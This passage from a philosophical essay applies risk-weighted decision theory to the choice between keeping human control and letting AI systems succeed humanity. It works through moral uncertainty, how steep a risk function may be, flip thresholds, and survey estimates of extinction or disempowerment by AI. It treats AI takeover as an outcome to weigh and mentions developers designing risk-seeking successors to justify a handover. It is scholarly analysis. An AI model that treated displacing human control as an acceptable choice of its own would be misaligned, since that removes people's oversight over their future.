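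Suppose we have a 1% credence in a theory that values the AI-populated world at 1,000,000. At k = 2 that credence gets a weight of 0.0001, which still adds about 100 to succession's score. If the theory instead values that world at −1,000,000, the same credence gets a weight of 0.0199 and subtracts about 19,900. So a risk-averse chooser who applies r to moral theories remains vulnerable to fanatical ones, and is far more vulnerable to those that give the world an extremely negative value.

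Baker adds that someone who takes moral uncertainty seriously should also be unsure whether to apply risk aversion to it at all, and that no agreed theory settles this further doubt. I find the case for including moral doubts stronger than the case for leaving them out, provided the chooser can compare the theories on a common scale, which REU needs to give a score.

### Views that rank every succession last

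From an impartial point of view, replacement by AI need not be a catastrophe. Greaves argues that humans are special because of their intelligence and high degree of sentience, so a takeover by other beings that have both could be fine. People who see humanity as worth conserving may disagree. Mogensen notes that they will naturally define humanity by physical and mental similarity to people alive now, so they may not count radically alien descendants as a continuation of it.

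On the strictest version of such a view, every future that AI systems shape ranks below every future that could follow from human control. Human control then stochastically dominates AI succession, whatever the value of k and however confident we are that the successors would be conscious. Putting the AI-populated world at the bottom makes sense here because its rank reflects a judgement about that world rather than ignorance of its value.

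That judgement is very demanding. Human control might end in an empty world, so anyone who holds the strict view has to rank a dead planet above a galaxy of wonderful artificial lives. If human control also risked astronomical suffering, they would have to rank even that suffering above the flourishing AI world. I doubt that many people who want humanity to survive would go so far.

On a milder view, any decent human future is better than an AI-populated one, but happy AI successors are better than nobody. Suppose a flourishing AI world is worth 30 on this view, a little less than the modest human future. In the running example, human control still dominates, because it is more likely to avoid emptiness and always leads to something better when it does. But if succession were certain to produce the flourishing AI world, it would score 30 at every k, while the score for human control would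 fall below 30 once k exceeded about 2.8. A very cautious agent would then choose succession, despite preferring humans, because human control has a 10% chance of leaving nobody.

Others may think that handing over control is bad in itself but that a good enough result could make up for it. If we subtract a fixed number of points for the handover from every outcome of succession, succession's score falls by that number at every k. In the running example, human control scores higher under expected utility if the deduction is above 18, and at k = 2 if it is above 3.

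These views also depend on who counts as human. Mogensen imagines a future with no human organisms but billions of minds emulated from brain scans, with a psychology much like ours. If they count as human, their world doesn't belong at the bottom of the ranking. Someone might also care less about similarity than about whether good values govern the future, and accept very alien descendants as long as they became alien for the right reasons. For that person, the danger of succession is that the AI systems might have bad values, which is a reason to split the AI-populated world further by the values of the systems in charge.

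Finally, a person might give some credence to the view that humanity must remain in control. Suppose that on this view a flourishing AI world is worth no more than an empty one, while the other futures keep their values. In the running example, an expected utility maximiser would choose human control only if their credence in this view were above 30%. At k = 2, a credence of about 8% is enough if we average over moral theories, and about 4% is enough if we also apply the risk function across them.

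## How steep the risk function may be

Most of the verdicts so far use k = 2 to represent a cautious agent. Nothing yet shows whether a sensible person could be that cautious, or more so. An exponent is hard to judge by itself, so it helps to look at the guarantees an agent with that exponent would accept in place of a gamble.

| Steepness k | Guarantee as good as a 50% chance of 100 | Guarantee as good as an 80% chance of 100 | Guarantee as good as a 10% chance of 100 | Weight of the worse half of outcomes compared with the better half |
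|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 80 | 10 | Equal |
| 1.5 | 35 | 72 | 3 | 1.8 times |
| 2 | 25 | 64 | 1 | 3 times |
| 2.585 | 17 | 56 | 0.3 | 5 times |

These amounts are utility, not money, and a losing gamble always yields zero. The last column also shows when the agent would risk a loss. If every year of good life is worth the same, someone with k = 2 would risk losing one year on a coin toss only if winning added more than three.

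Whole-number values of k are easier to interpret. At k = 2, a gamble is worth the average result of playing it twice, independently, and keeping the worse outcome. At k = 3, it is worth the average of the worst of three plays. For example, two coin tosses both come up heads a quarter of the time, so at k = 2 a toss that pays 100 on heads and nothing on tails is worth 25. Succession scores 36 in the running example because two independent attempts at it would both lead to a flourishing future 36% of the time.

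We can't easily infer a person's k from their everyday behaviour, because most everyday gambles recur and their risks, as in Zhao's medical example, mostly even out. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, compares a coin toss for $10 with a certain $4. If each dollar is worth the same, someone with k = 2 values one toss at $2.50 and takes the $4. But they value a series of 100 tosses at about $472, more than the $400 they could have for certain. Buchak concludes that differences in risk attitude matter most in one-off choices with very unequal outcomes. Handing the future to AI systems would be such a choice, so two people who have made similar bets all their lives could still disagree about it.

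### Buchak's limit

Buchak thinks practical reasoning has two aims, making sure the worse outcomes aren't too bad and giving the better ones a chance to be very good. People may balance these aims in many ways, within limits. She guesses that a reasonable person could care about the bottom half of consequences five times as much as the top half, and that this is close to the limit, though she calls the guess very speculative. This weighting is far more cautious than most people's, but she notes that people gave roughly this much priority to the worse-off half of patients in a hypothetical choice about medical outcomes.

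Mogensen turns Buchak's remark into a condition on the risk function. If the bottom half gets five sixths of the weight, the top half gets one sixth, so r(1/2) = 1/6. For a power function this means 0.5^k = 1/6, so k = log 6 / log 2, or about 2.585. Buchak works through the nearby value k = 2.5, which gives 2.5% of the weight to the worst 1% of consequences and 12% to the worst 5%.

In the running example without suffering, succession leads by 46.5 to about 36 at k = 1.5, but human control leads by 30.6 to 26.7 at Buchak's limit. If the limit were 2, no reasonable agent with a power function would prefer human control in that example. The verdict therefore depends on a limit that Buchak offers only as a rough idea.

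Her clearer cases do little to settle the limit. She imagines someone who values a successful career in music at 10, a successful career in law at 1 and failure at 0, and who is 99% likely to succeed in law. If their chance in music is 10%, she finds either choice reasonable. If it is 98%, she thinks choosing law would be too cautious, but a power function favours law there only when k is above about 227. The true limit must be far lower than that, because an agent with k = 10 would prefer a guaranteed 0.1 to a 50% chance of 100, which hardly anyone would think sensible. Still, it is hard to say why the limit should be 2.6 rather than 2 or 4.

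Buchak does rule out maximin, because it ignores the second aim altogether.

### The shape of the curve

Fixing r(1/2) at one sixth fixes only one point on the curve, and many curves pass through it. Consider a rule that gives a share δ of the weight to the worst possible outcome and shares out the rest according to probability. An option then scores

δ × (value of its worst outcome) + (1 − δ) × (expected utility)

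This is a rank-dependent rule with r(p) = (1 − δ) × p for every p below 1, and r(1) = 1. Pettigrew's conditions exclude it because its risk function jumps at p = 1, but Buchak's allow it.

In the example without suffering, the worst outcome of both options is the empty world, worth 0. Human control scores 42 × (1 − δ) and succession scores 60 × (1 − δ), so succession scores higher for every δ below 1. An agent with δ = 2/3 gives the worse outcome of a coin toss five times as much weight as the better one, as does an agent with k = 2.585. But the agent with δ = 2/3 prefers succession, by 20 to 14, while the agent with k = 2.585 prefers human control.

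A small chance of suffering has the opposite effect. If only succession carries the 2% chance of a suffering-filled world, succession has an expected utility of 58 and a worst outcome of −100. Human control then ranks higher once δ exceeds 16/116, or about 0.14. That is very little caution by everyday standards, since an agent with that δ would still value a coin toss between 0 and 100 at 43, rather than 50.

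Descriptive research suggests a third shape. In their 1992 paper on cumulative prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman gave the weight of a probability p of a gain as

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

with γ = 0.61. This curve is shaped like a reversed S. It raises a 1% chance of the best outcome to a weight of 5.5% and lowers a 99% chance to about 91%, so both extremes get extra weight. The table below applies it to the whole ranking from the worst outcome upwards, without separating gains from losses, and compares it with two other rules that agree with it about coin tosses.

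| Rule | Value of a 50% chance of 100 | Human control | Succession without suffering | Succession with a 2% chance of suffering | Weight of that 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power function, k = 1.25 | 42 | 38.4 | 52.8 | 50.3 | 2.5% |
| Extra weight on the worst outcome, δ = 0.16 | 42 | 35.3 | 50.4 | 32.7 | 17.7% |
| Tversky and Kahneman's curve, γ = 0.61 | 42 | 39.6 | 47.4 | 34.5 | 12.9% |

All three agents favour succession when there is no risk of suffering. With the 2% risk, the first still favours it by a wide margin and the other two switch to human control. We could not have predicted this from their attitude to coin tosses, so calibrating on coin tosses alone can miss how an agent treats small chances of the worst outcome, which matters most here.

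The rule with δ handles very small risks badly. At δ = 0.16, human control would still lead by 35.3 to 34.4 if succession's chance of suffering were one in a trillion. If human control also had a one-in-a-trillion chance of suffering, succession would again lead, this time by 15 points. Nobody could know the probabilities well enough to use such a rule. The reversed-S function avoids the jump but is very steep near certainty, so it remains sensitive to small risks.

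### How people weigh probabilities

Tversky and Kahneman estimated their curve from the choices of 25 graduate students. A computer showed each student a gamble, such as a 25% chance of $150 and a 75% chance of $50, next to a list of guaranteed amounts. The students marked which amounts they preferred to the gamble, then did the same with a narrower list to locate the point where they switched. The 0.61 figure comes from the median responses to gambles on gains.

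Later studies have broadly confirmed the shape. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues combine 812 estimates from 166 papers in *Meta-Analysis of Prospect Theory Parameters* and find that, on average, people respond less to a change in probability in the middle of the range than near impossibility or certainty. But the estimates vary enormously between studies, and most of that variation is unexplained. People also tend to give rare events too much weight when someone describes the odds to them, and too little when they learn the odds from experience. Choices about the long-run future can only rely on described odds.

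The estimates also depend on the formula being fitted. Babula and Park used choices that 70 people made for real rewards to fit standard prospect theory and a variant that counts probabilities in a single direction for gains and losses alike, as risk-weighted expected utility does. The two models were equivalent with a flexible two-parameter weighting function. With Tversky and Kahneman's one-parameter function, the estimates of utility and probability weighting interfered with each other. So a parameter of 0.61 estimated under one theory may not mean the same thing under another.

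Mogensen notes that diminishing returns can make someone dislike risky payouts even if their risk function isn't convex. Researchers who use experiments with money to measure the risk function therefore have to separate its effect from that of diminishing returns, and their answer depends on how they do it.

Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, reviewed research on how people judge social risks to see whether they dislike a wider spread of possible losses when the expected loss stays the same. A catastrophe-averse person would, for example, rather have ten people die for certain than face a 1% chance that a thousand die. The review found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. This makes it harder to justify a steep risk function by appealing to what people already think about catastrophes, though none of the disasters studied would have ended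 or replaced humanity.

Even with perfect measurements, we wouldn't know which attitudes are permissible. Some of the weighting may have causes that people wouldn't endorse as reasons. Pachur, Murphy and Hertwig (2018), in *Prospect theory reflects selective allocation of attention*, suggest that we can interpret people's sensitivity to probabilities in terms of where their attention goes. In the first of two experiments testing such links, they tracked participants' attention to outcomes and probabilities before they chose. If a person underweights a probability because they barely looked at it, their choice reflects an oversight as much as a view about risk.

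The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a similar complaint about precaution in public policy, which he attributes to people dwelling on harms and neglecting how likely they are. Buchak accepts that people estimate probabilities badly and that it is irrational to change one's choice when the same options are described differently. But she thinks a person can understand the odds and still give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities. An experiment that records only choices may not show whether someone misjudged the odds or understood them and gave bad outcomes extra weight.

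The measurements matter on views that take the risk function from the people a decision affects. Pettigrew cites studies finding that most people are risk-averse, and expects future people to be much the same. However, a reversed-S curve doesn't support his argument for extinction the way a convex one does. If we extend Tversky and Kahneman's curve to the tiny probabilities in his model, the long happy future gets roughly ten times as much weight as the long miserable one, and survival ranks far above extinction. No experiment has tested the curve at a probability of one in ten million, so this result isn't an argument for survival, but it shows that "most people are risk-averse" is too vague a premise for his conclusion.

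### Whose attitude to risk counts

Even if philosophers agreed on the range of reasonable risk functions, someone would still have to pick one for a decision that affects everyone. Pettigrew first suggests that the chooser should use their own. Morality would determine how good each future is, and the chooser would supply the probabilities and the attitude to risk.

The trouble with this is that two officials who agreed on every fact and value could rightly make opposite decisions about the whole future, just because one was more cautious by temperament. Mogensen compares it to paternalism, since the chooser acts for other people's sake but overrides those people's view of which risks are worth taking. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh are less worried. They see little reason to defer to someone's attitude to risk if it is a personal judgement about how to pursue their goals and not part of what is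 good for them. They make a possible exception for legal proxies and elected representatives, which would cover a government deciding on succession, at least with respect to its own citizens.

Under Buchak's alternative, the Risk Principle, we should choose for another person using that person's risk attitude if we know it, and otherwise the most cautious reasonable attitude. Suppose an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and the injury is equally likely to be a spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful, whereas ice is fairly safe either way. Buchak thinks we should apply ice unless we know that he would take the gamble. Nobody could then reasonably complain that we had exposed him to too much risk.

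Buchak extends this to future people, whose attitudes we don't know. In her simplified climate example, unrestricted industry has a 5% chance of causing drastic warming, and strict limits reduce that to 1%. Drastic warming would lower future people's utility by 10,000 units and present people's by 1,000. If it doesn't happen, everyone is 500 units better off under unrestricted industry than under strict limits. Future people would then prefer the limits at any k above about 1.2, while present people would prefer industry at any k below about 9.8. Buchak argues that society must give future people's presumed caution at least equal weight, because they are at least as numerous and have more at stake.

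Applied to succession, the principle points to k = 2.585, which favours human control in the running example. But its verdict still depends on the shape of the risk function, which is uncertain. Buchak defines the most cautious attitude point by point, taking for each p the lowest r(p) that any reasonable function gives. If the curves with k = 2.585 and δ = 2/3 were both reasonable, the combined function would be at least as cautious as either curve at every p, yet it would favour succession by 20 to about 12. Buchak tentatively assumes that the combined function is convex, but this one isn't.

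The main objection to the Risk Principle is that it lets a person who ends up in a bad outcome complain that we were too bold, but doesn't let a person who misses a wonderful outcome complain that we were too timid. Buchak admits that she doesn't know why this should be so, and appeals to ordinary practice. A carpool driver with broken seatbelts needs the passengers' permission to drive them, but doesn't need permission to make them late by getting the seatbelts repaired. Pettigrew finds the principle too strong, because it would forbid taking a risk on someone's behalf even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that they would refuse it. Nebel argues in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism* that when Buchak uses the same cautious default to choose between social policies, it can favour policies that everyone affected would reject.

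Pettigrew prefers a weighted average of the risk functions of the people affected, which gives extra weight to the cautious and applies only where the decision might cause harm. He imagines a climber leading seven others up a mountain on one rope. Three of the eight would rather turn back than risk a fall, and she has no time to consult them. He thinks she should turn back, although most of the group would go on.

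In the running example, averaging the functions gives the same result as averaging the scores. If some people have k = 1 and the rest, who are more cautious, have k = 2.585, the cautious group needs about 82% of the total weight before human control scores higher than AI succession. If that group made up three eighths of the population, as in the mountain example, each of its members would need nearly eight times the weight of anyone else.

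Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think the climbing case has a simpler explanation, a duty not to expose people to serious risks of harm without their consent. That duty would also explain why we may give a friend a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash without knowing the friend's attitude to risk. If they are right, the case gives us a reason to ask people before handing over control, but no reason to use a higher k. One of the more even-handed methods they mention is to average all reasonable attitudes. Averaging evenly over every k from 1 to 2.585 puts succession ahead by 41.1 to 34.8, and adding moderately risk-seeking attitudes, which Buchak also considers reasonable, would widen the gap. Another method is to prefer an option only if it ranks higher under every reasonable attitude, which leaves neither option preferred in the running example.

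Mogensen objects that averaging can override the preferences of the people whose risk attitudes we average. Suppose Afryea and Beom-seok each have a welfare of 5, and we could toss a coin to decide which of them gets 11 and which gets 0. Both have k = 2, so each values the toss at 2.75 and would rather keep the 5. But total welfare would rise from 10 to 11 however the coin landed, so a rule that applies their shared risk function to the total would require the toss. Pettigrew replies that we need to justify only our choice of risk function to them. Mogensen finds this unconvincing because the total involves no risk here, so any other risk function would give the same answer.

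We could instead work out how good the gamble is for each person and add up the results. Mogensen thinks this better respects people's attitudes to risk, but this method fails when the choice determines who will exist. A person who exists in only some of the possible futures has no level of welfare in the others, so the gamble has no defined value for them. This applies to nearly everyone in the long-run future, whether humans keep control or AI succeeds them. Mogensen finds it reasonable to count only people who are certain to exist, but respect for risk attitudes would then have little bearing on the long run.

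He also tests a repair that first scores each possible population given that it exists, then applies the risk function across populations. In one example, three equally likely states have different populations with total welfare of 4, 10 and 10, and the gamble scores 6.67 at k = 2. Adding one person with a life worth living to the third state gives it the same population as the second, so the method merges the two states and the score falls to 4.56. Entering an AI-populated world of unknown value as a single outcome makes the same mistake.

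Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add that our choices can affect which risk attitudes future people have. In one of their examples, a couple's child will have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life wherever the couple lives. A child raised in a quiet suburb would become cautious, and a different child, raised in the city, would become bold and have a slightly worse life, whether happy or unhappy. If the parents judge each option by the attitude of the child it would produce, they should choose the city even though the suburb offers the same odds of slightly better lives, because only the bold child would consider the gamble a good one.

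The problem is more serious with AI successors, because developers might be able to design the successors' attitude to risk. A company that wanted to justify a dangerous handover could build risk-seeking successors and then defer to their attitude to risk.

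## At what thresholds the preference reverses

In the running example, with no risk of suffering, succession beats human control at k = 2 and loses to it at k = 2.585, so the preference must reverse somewhere in between. A little algebra gives this flip threshold and also shows when no threshold exists and when there can be two.

### The difference, rank by rank

List every future that either option could lead to, from worst to best, with values u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ … ≤ uₙ. Let Hᵢ be the probability that human control leads to a future at least as good as the i-th on the list, and let Sᵢ be the same probability for succession. Both REU calculations start from u₁, so it cancels out when we subtract one from the other. What remains is

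REU(human control) − REU(succession) = (u₂ − u₁) × [r(H₂) − r(S₂)] + (u₃ − u₂) × [r(H₃) − r(S₃)] + … + (uₙ − uₙ₋₁) × [r(Hₙ) − r(Sₙ)]

Each term multiplies a step in value by the difference between the options' transformed chances of reaching at least that rank. A term is positive if human control is more likely to reach that rank, and negative if succession is. Because r is increasing, its shape can affect a term's size but not its sign.

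Without a suffering-filled world, the example has two terms:

40 × (0.9^k − 0.6^k) − 60 × (0.6^k − 0.1^k)

At k = 2, human control's advantage in avoiding an empty world is 18 and succession's advantage in reaching a flourishing one is 21, so succession leads by 3. The two advantages are equal at k ≈ 2.23, and human control leads above that. An equal chance of a suffering-filled world under both options cancels out and doesn't change this threshold. Like every threshold in the example, this one rests on invented values and probabilities.

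The threshold is sensitive to the assumed probabilities. If succession had a 55% chance of leading to a flourishing future instead of 60%, the threshold would be about 1.8, and with a 65% chance it would be about 2.8. Buchak's tentative limit of 2.585 falls between these values, so a change of five percentage points can decide whether any reasonable agent with a power function prefers human control.

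At an 80% chance the threshold is about 7.8, and it rises without limit as the chance approaches 90%. At 90%, succession stochastically dominates human control, so no term in the sum favours human control and no threshold exists. The same holds whenever one option dominates the other, for instance if the modest future is worse than an empty one. Attitudes to risk make no difference to such a choice, so two people who disagree about it must disagree about the values or the probabilities.

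### One crossing, and at most one reversal

In the example, human control is more likely to reach the lower rank and succession is more likely to reach the upper one, so the advantage changes sides once as we go up the ranking. When there is only one such change, making the risk function more convex can turn a preference for succession into a preference for human control, but never the reverse.

The probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome falls as we go up the ranking, so human control's advantages at the lower ranks involve high probabilities and succession's advantages at the upper ranks involve lower ones. In the example, human control's advantage covers the stretch from 0.6 to 0.9, and succession's covers 0.1 to 0.6. A more convex r is steeper at high probabilities relative to low ones, so it enlarges human control's advantages relative to succession's. If human control's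 advantages already outweigh succession's, they still will under a more convex r.

Before r transforms the probabilities, human control's advantage is 40 × 0.3 = 12 and succession's is 60 × 0.5 = 30. Human control is therefore preferred if r's average slope between 0.6 and 0.9 is more than 2.5 times its average slope between 0.1 and 0.6. The ratio of these slopes is 1 at k = 1, about 2.1 at k = 2 and about 3.1 at k = 2.585.

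This test works for any risk function, not just p^k. A rule that puts extra weight δ on the worst outcome and is otherwise linear has a ratio of 1 for every δ below 1, which is why it always favoured succession when neither option risked suffering. A single crossing therefore means there is at most one reversal, and there may be none. Power functions always favour human control once k is large enough, because the ratio grows without limit as k rises.

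Human control's lead peaks at about 16.6 points near k = 6, then shrinks towards zero as both scores approach the value of the worst outcome. But it never becomes negative, so the preference stays the same.

Economists have long known a similar result for expected utility, where a more curved utility function represents greater caution. *Playing it Safe* (2023) traces it to papers by Karlin and Novikoff (1963), Hammond (1974), Lambert and Hey (1979) and Jewitt (1987). It also stresses that whether two gambles cross once depends on their probabilities, so people with different beliefs about the same two options may disagree on whether the result applies.

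The result also requires a clear sense in which one risk function is more cautious than another. *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large under Rank-Dependent Utility* (2015) provides an index of caution for agents whose utility is linear, as it is here. The index is the rate at which the weighting function's slope changes, divided by the slope. If one person's index is at least as high as another's at every probability, the first person will pay at least as much to avoid the small gambles the paper studies. For r(p) = p^k the index is (k − 1)/p, which rises with k at every p, so a higher k means more caution at every probability. Tversky and Kahneman's reversed-S curve is not convex, so we can't rank it against the power functions in this way, and the guarantee of at most one reversal doesn't cover a switch between that curve and a power function.

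The preference also reverses only once in Pettigrew's extinction model, but there extinction is the safer option. The Quiet End Foundation is very slightly more likely to avoid the long miserable future, while the Happy Future Fund is more likely to bring about the mediocre and happy ones. So extinction is preferred at every k above about 1.4.

The running example would still have a single crossing if only succession could lead to a suffering-filled world. With a 2% chance of that world, human control is more likely to avoid suffering and more likely to avoid emptiness, while succession is still more likely to lead to a flourishing future. The threshold falls from 2.23 to 1.94 because human control gains an advantage at the bottom rank.

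### Two crossings, and a preference that flips back

The comparison changes if only human control carries the 2% chance of a suffering-filled world. Succession is then more likely to avoid that world (100% against 98%), human control is more likely to lead to a future that is at least modest (90% against 60%), and succession is more likely to lead to a flourishing one. Because the advantage switches sides twice, the preference can also reverse twice.

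| Steepness k | Avoiding suffering | Empty to modest | Modest to flourishing | Human control's overall lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | +12 | −30 | −20 |
| 2 | −4.0 | +18 | −21 | −7.0 |
| 5 | −9.6 | +20.5 | −4.7 | +6.2 |
| 20 | −33.2 | +4.9 | 0.0 | −28.4 |

A plus sign marks an advantage for human control. An expected utility maximiser chooses succession mainly for its better chance of flourishing. That advantage shrinks as k rises, and at about 2.74 human control becomes preferable because it is more likely to avoid an empty world. At about 8.2 the preference returns to succession because succession carries no risk of suffering.

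At very high k, only the chance of the worst outcome counts. A 90% chance of doing better than an empty world has a weight of 0.59 at k = 5 but only 0.12 at k = 20, so human control's advantage in avoiding emptiness shrinks. The 2% chance of suffering has a weight of about 0.10 at k = 5 and 0.33 at k = 20, and this weight approaches 1 as k increases further. An extremely cautious agent therefore chooses succession, as someone following maximin would.

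Each term in the sum favours the same option at every k, but the total does not. Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025), in *Comparative risk attitude and the aggregation of single-crossing*, link comparisons of risk aversion to Quah and Strulovici's (2012) condition for when every weighted average of functions that change sign at most once also changes sign at most once. Roughly, the condition requires that, in every pair of terms favouring different options, the same option's term grows relative to the other as k rises. The terms here don't meet this condition. Between k = 1 and k = 5, human control's advantage in avoiding emptiness rises from 0.4 to 4.4 times succession's advantage in reaching a flourishing future, but falls from 6 to about 2 times succession's advantage in avoiding suffering.

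The preference doesn't necessarily reverse twice when there are two crossings. If the chance of suffering under human control were above about 3.5%, succession would be preferred at every k, even though neither option would dominate the other.

The second reversal, back to succession, probably has little practical importance. At k = 8.2, a 50% chance of 100 is worth only about 0.3, which is far more caution than Buchak considers reasonable. In this example, the second reversal never comes at a k below 4, however likely or severe the suffering under human control alone, so it stays outside the reasonable range. The first reversal matters more because it comes at k = 2.74, just above Buchak's limit. If human control alone carries the 2% risk, every agent with a power function between k = 1 and that limit therefore prefers succession.

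Still, when there are two crossings, someone more cautious than a supporter of human control may not support it. The common assumption that caution favours one side holds when there is only one crossing.

### How likely, or how bad, the suffering has to be

The same formula gives thresholds for the other inputs. We have already covered the break-even value of the modest future and the required credence in AI consciousness. To find the threshold for suffering, we again assume that only succession carries the risk, and that any probability given to the suffering-filled world is taken from the empty one.

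Let L be succession's lead without any suffering, and let s be the chance of suffering. The choice tips to human control when the loss from suffering equals the lead, so

(depth of suffering below zero) × (1 − (1 − s)^k) = L

| Steepness k | Succession's lead without suffering | Chance that tips the choice if suffering is worth −100 | Value that tips the choice if the chance is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
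| 1 | 18 | 18% | −1,800 |
| 1.5 | 10.4 | 7.1% | about −697 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5% | about −151 |

If astronomical suffering is as bad as the flourishing future is good, an expected utility maximiser would prefer succession until the chance of that suffering reached 18%. For a risk-averse agent with k = 2, a 1.5% chance is enough to reverse the preference. Above k = 2.23, the agent prefers human control even when the calculation includes no suffering.

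For small chances, the weight of the worst outcome is roughly k times its probability, so the preference depends on the chance of suffering multiplied by its depth. The preference reverses when this product reaches L/k, which falls by a factor of twelve, from 18 at k = 1 to about 7 at k = 1.5 and 1.5 at k = 2.

Very small risks therefore matter only to people who think the suffering would be enormously bad. At k = 2, a one-in-a-million chance of the suffering-filled world changes the choice only if that world is worse than −1.5 million, or 15,000 times as bad as the flourishing future is good. A classical utilitarian could ignore a risk that small unless the suffering-filled world were far larger than the flourishing one.

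If both options carry some risk, the choice depends on the gap between the two risks. With a 5% chance of suffering under human control, the chance under succession would have to be about 6.6% to reverse the preference at k = 2. That gap of 1.6 percentage points is close to the 1.5 needed when human control carries no risk.

A small gap in the other direction can change the choice of a more cautious person. At k = 2.585, human control leads by about 4 points if neither option risks suffering. That lead would disappear if human control alone had a 1.5% chance of leading to a suffering-filled world. So within the range of k that Buchak allows, a difference of one or two percentage points in the chance of astronomical suffering, which is smaller than anyone could measure, can decide the case for or against AI succession.

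### What the published forecasts measure

AI researchers have often estimated the probability of very bad outcomes, and some of their estimates are close to the probabilities in the example. One survey's median estimate of the risk from AI is 10%, but this measures something different from the example's 10% chance of an empty world under human control.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Respondents were asked to assume that machines would at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% probability among long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median probability for extremely bad effects, such as human extinction, was 5%, and the mean was 9%. Most respondents (64%) gave some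 probability to both extremes.

Other questions asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and each respondent saw at most one version.

| Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |

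Losing control of advanced AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so that outcome can't be more likely by this route than from AI advances in general. Yet the group that answered the narrower question gave higher figures. Grace and colleagues warn that wording can strongly affect such answers, and that AI experts have no special skill at forecasting. They cite a study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates gave answers nearly six orders of magnitude apart depending on how they were asked about existential risk from AI.

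AI Impacts repeated its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median estimate for extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 5% to 10%, with a mean of 18.3%. Only about a tenth of the invited researchers took part, and AI Impacts thinks that people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented. The spread of opinion matters as much as the median. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%, so a quarter of respondents put the risk at 1% or lower and another quarter put it at 25% or higher.

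Individual forecasts vary even more, partly because they differ in time frame and conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the chance of extinction at about 50%, without a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

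Other surveys use a much lower bar for catastrophe. In the Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. But the study counts a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, and humanity could recover from either and still have a flourishing future. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports a poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, in which more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to an AI-caused catastrophe this century.

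Even the surveys about extinction don't match the four futures used here. "Extinction or disempowerment" could mean a dead planet, a galaxy of machines that feel nothing, humans living comfortably under AI rule, or a vast civilisation of happy AI systems. The first two are empty worlds, and the last is what supporters of succession hope for. Grace and colleagues' question about long-run effects has the same limitation because it asks about effects on humanity. A respondent who expected wonderful AI lives and no humans could reasonably have called that extremely bad.

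Participants in an Effective Altruism Forum debate ran into this problem in its *Discussion Thread*, while voting on whether to work on preventing extinction or on improving the futures in which "we" survive. The organisers had defined "we" as intelligent life originating on Earth, so an AI takeover that killed every human would count as survival if the AI lived on. One participant rejected this definition as far from the ordinary meaning and voted on a different basis. An organiser then suggested counting worlds with morally valuable digital minds as survival, and worlds run by an AI without moral value as extinction. But another participant asked about an AI system with a small amount of moral value in one of its parts. Anyone who asks for a probability of extinction has to settle such cases first, or the answers will mix futures that belong at opposite ends of the ranking.

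### When people try to keep control and fail

The surveys do bear on the chance that people who choose continued human control will lose it anyway, which the running example leaves out. That chance is part of the gamble they face, and it will matter more to someone who expects AI systems to be hard to control.

In the table below, human control fails with the probability in the first column and otherwise leads to the same futures as before. In the second column, failure always leads to an empty world. In the third, it leads to an unplanned succession with the same 60% chance of flourishing and 40% chance of emptiness as a deliberate one. The probabilities of 1%, 10% and 25% are the survey's quartiles and serve only to show how much the spread of opinion could matter.

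| Chance that human control fails | Threshold in k if failure leaves an empty world | Threshold in k if failure leads to an ordinary succession |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.23 | 2.23 |
| 1% | 2.29 | 2.25 |
| 10% | 3.05 | 2.41 |
| 25% | about 7.8 | 2.75 |

If failure leaves an empty world, the most cautious agent Buchak considers reasonable would still choose human control at a 5% chance of failure, the median answer in 2023. At 10%, the median a year later, the threshold is above Buchak's limit, and this agent would no longer choose human control. At one third or more, succession dominates, so no threshold exists.

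This treats every case in the survey's category as an empty world, which is surely too pessimistic. It also assumes that a deliberate handover would go no worse than in the example, but people who can't control AI systems may also be unable to choose good successors. If poor control also made succession less likely to lead to flourishing, the thresholds would fall again. So we can't tell which option a high estimate of the danger from AI counts against.

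### The missing estimates

To apply the formula to the real choice, a person would need the probability of each kind of future under human control and under succession. None of the surveys or individual forecasts above gives separate chances of an empty world or of flourishing for each option, with AI lives counted as well as human ones.

The figures for astronomical suffering are weaker still. Pettigrew assumes a one-in-ten-million chance of a long miserable future for his model, not as a forecast, and doesn't give separate chances for human and AI rule. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay compares the two, but by average amounts of suffering, not probabilities. One participant in the Effective Altruism Forum debate thought that futures under either human or AI control could contain vastly more suffering than the present world, but gave no probability for either.

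Risks shared by both options cancel out, so a rough estimate of the difference in risk between them would be more useful than a careful estimate of the total risk. There is currently no agreement even on which option is riskier, and the calculation depends first on that and then on the size of the difference.

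## Whether whole worlds are the right things to rank

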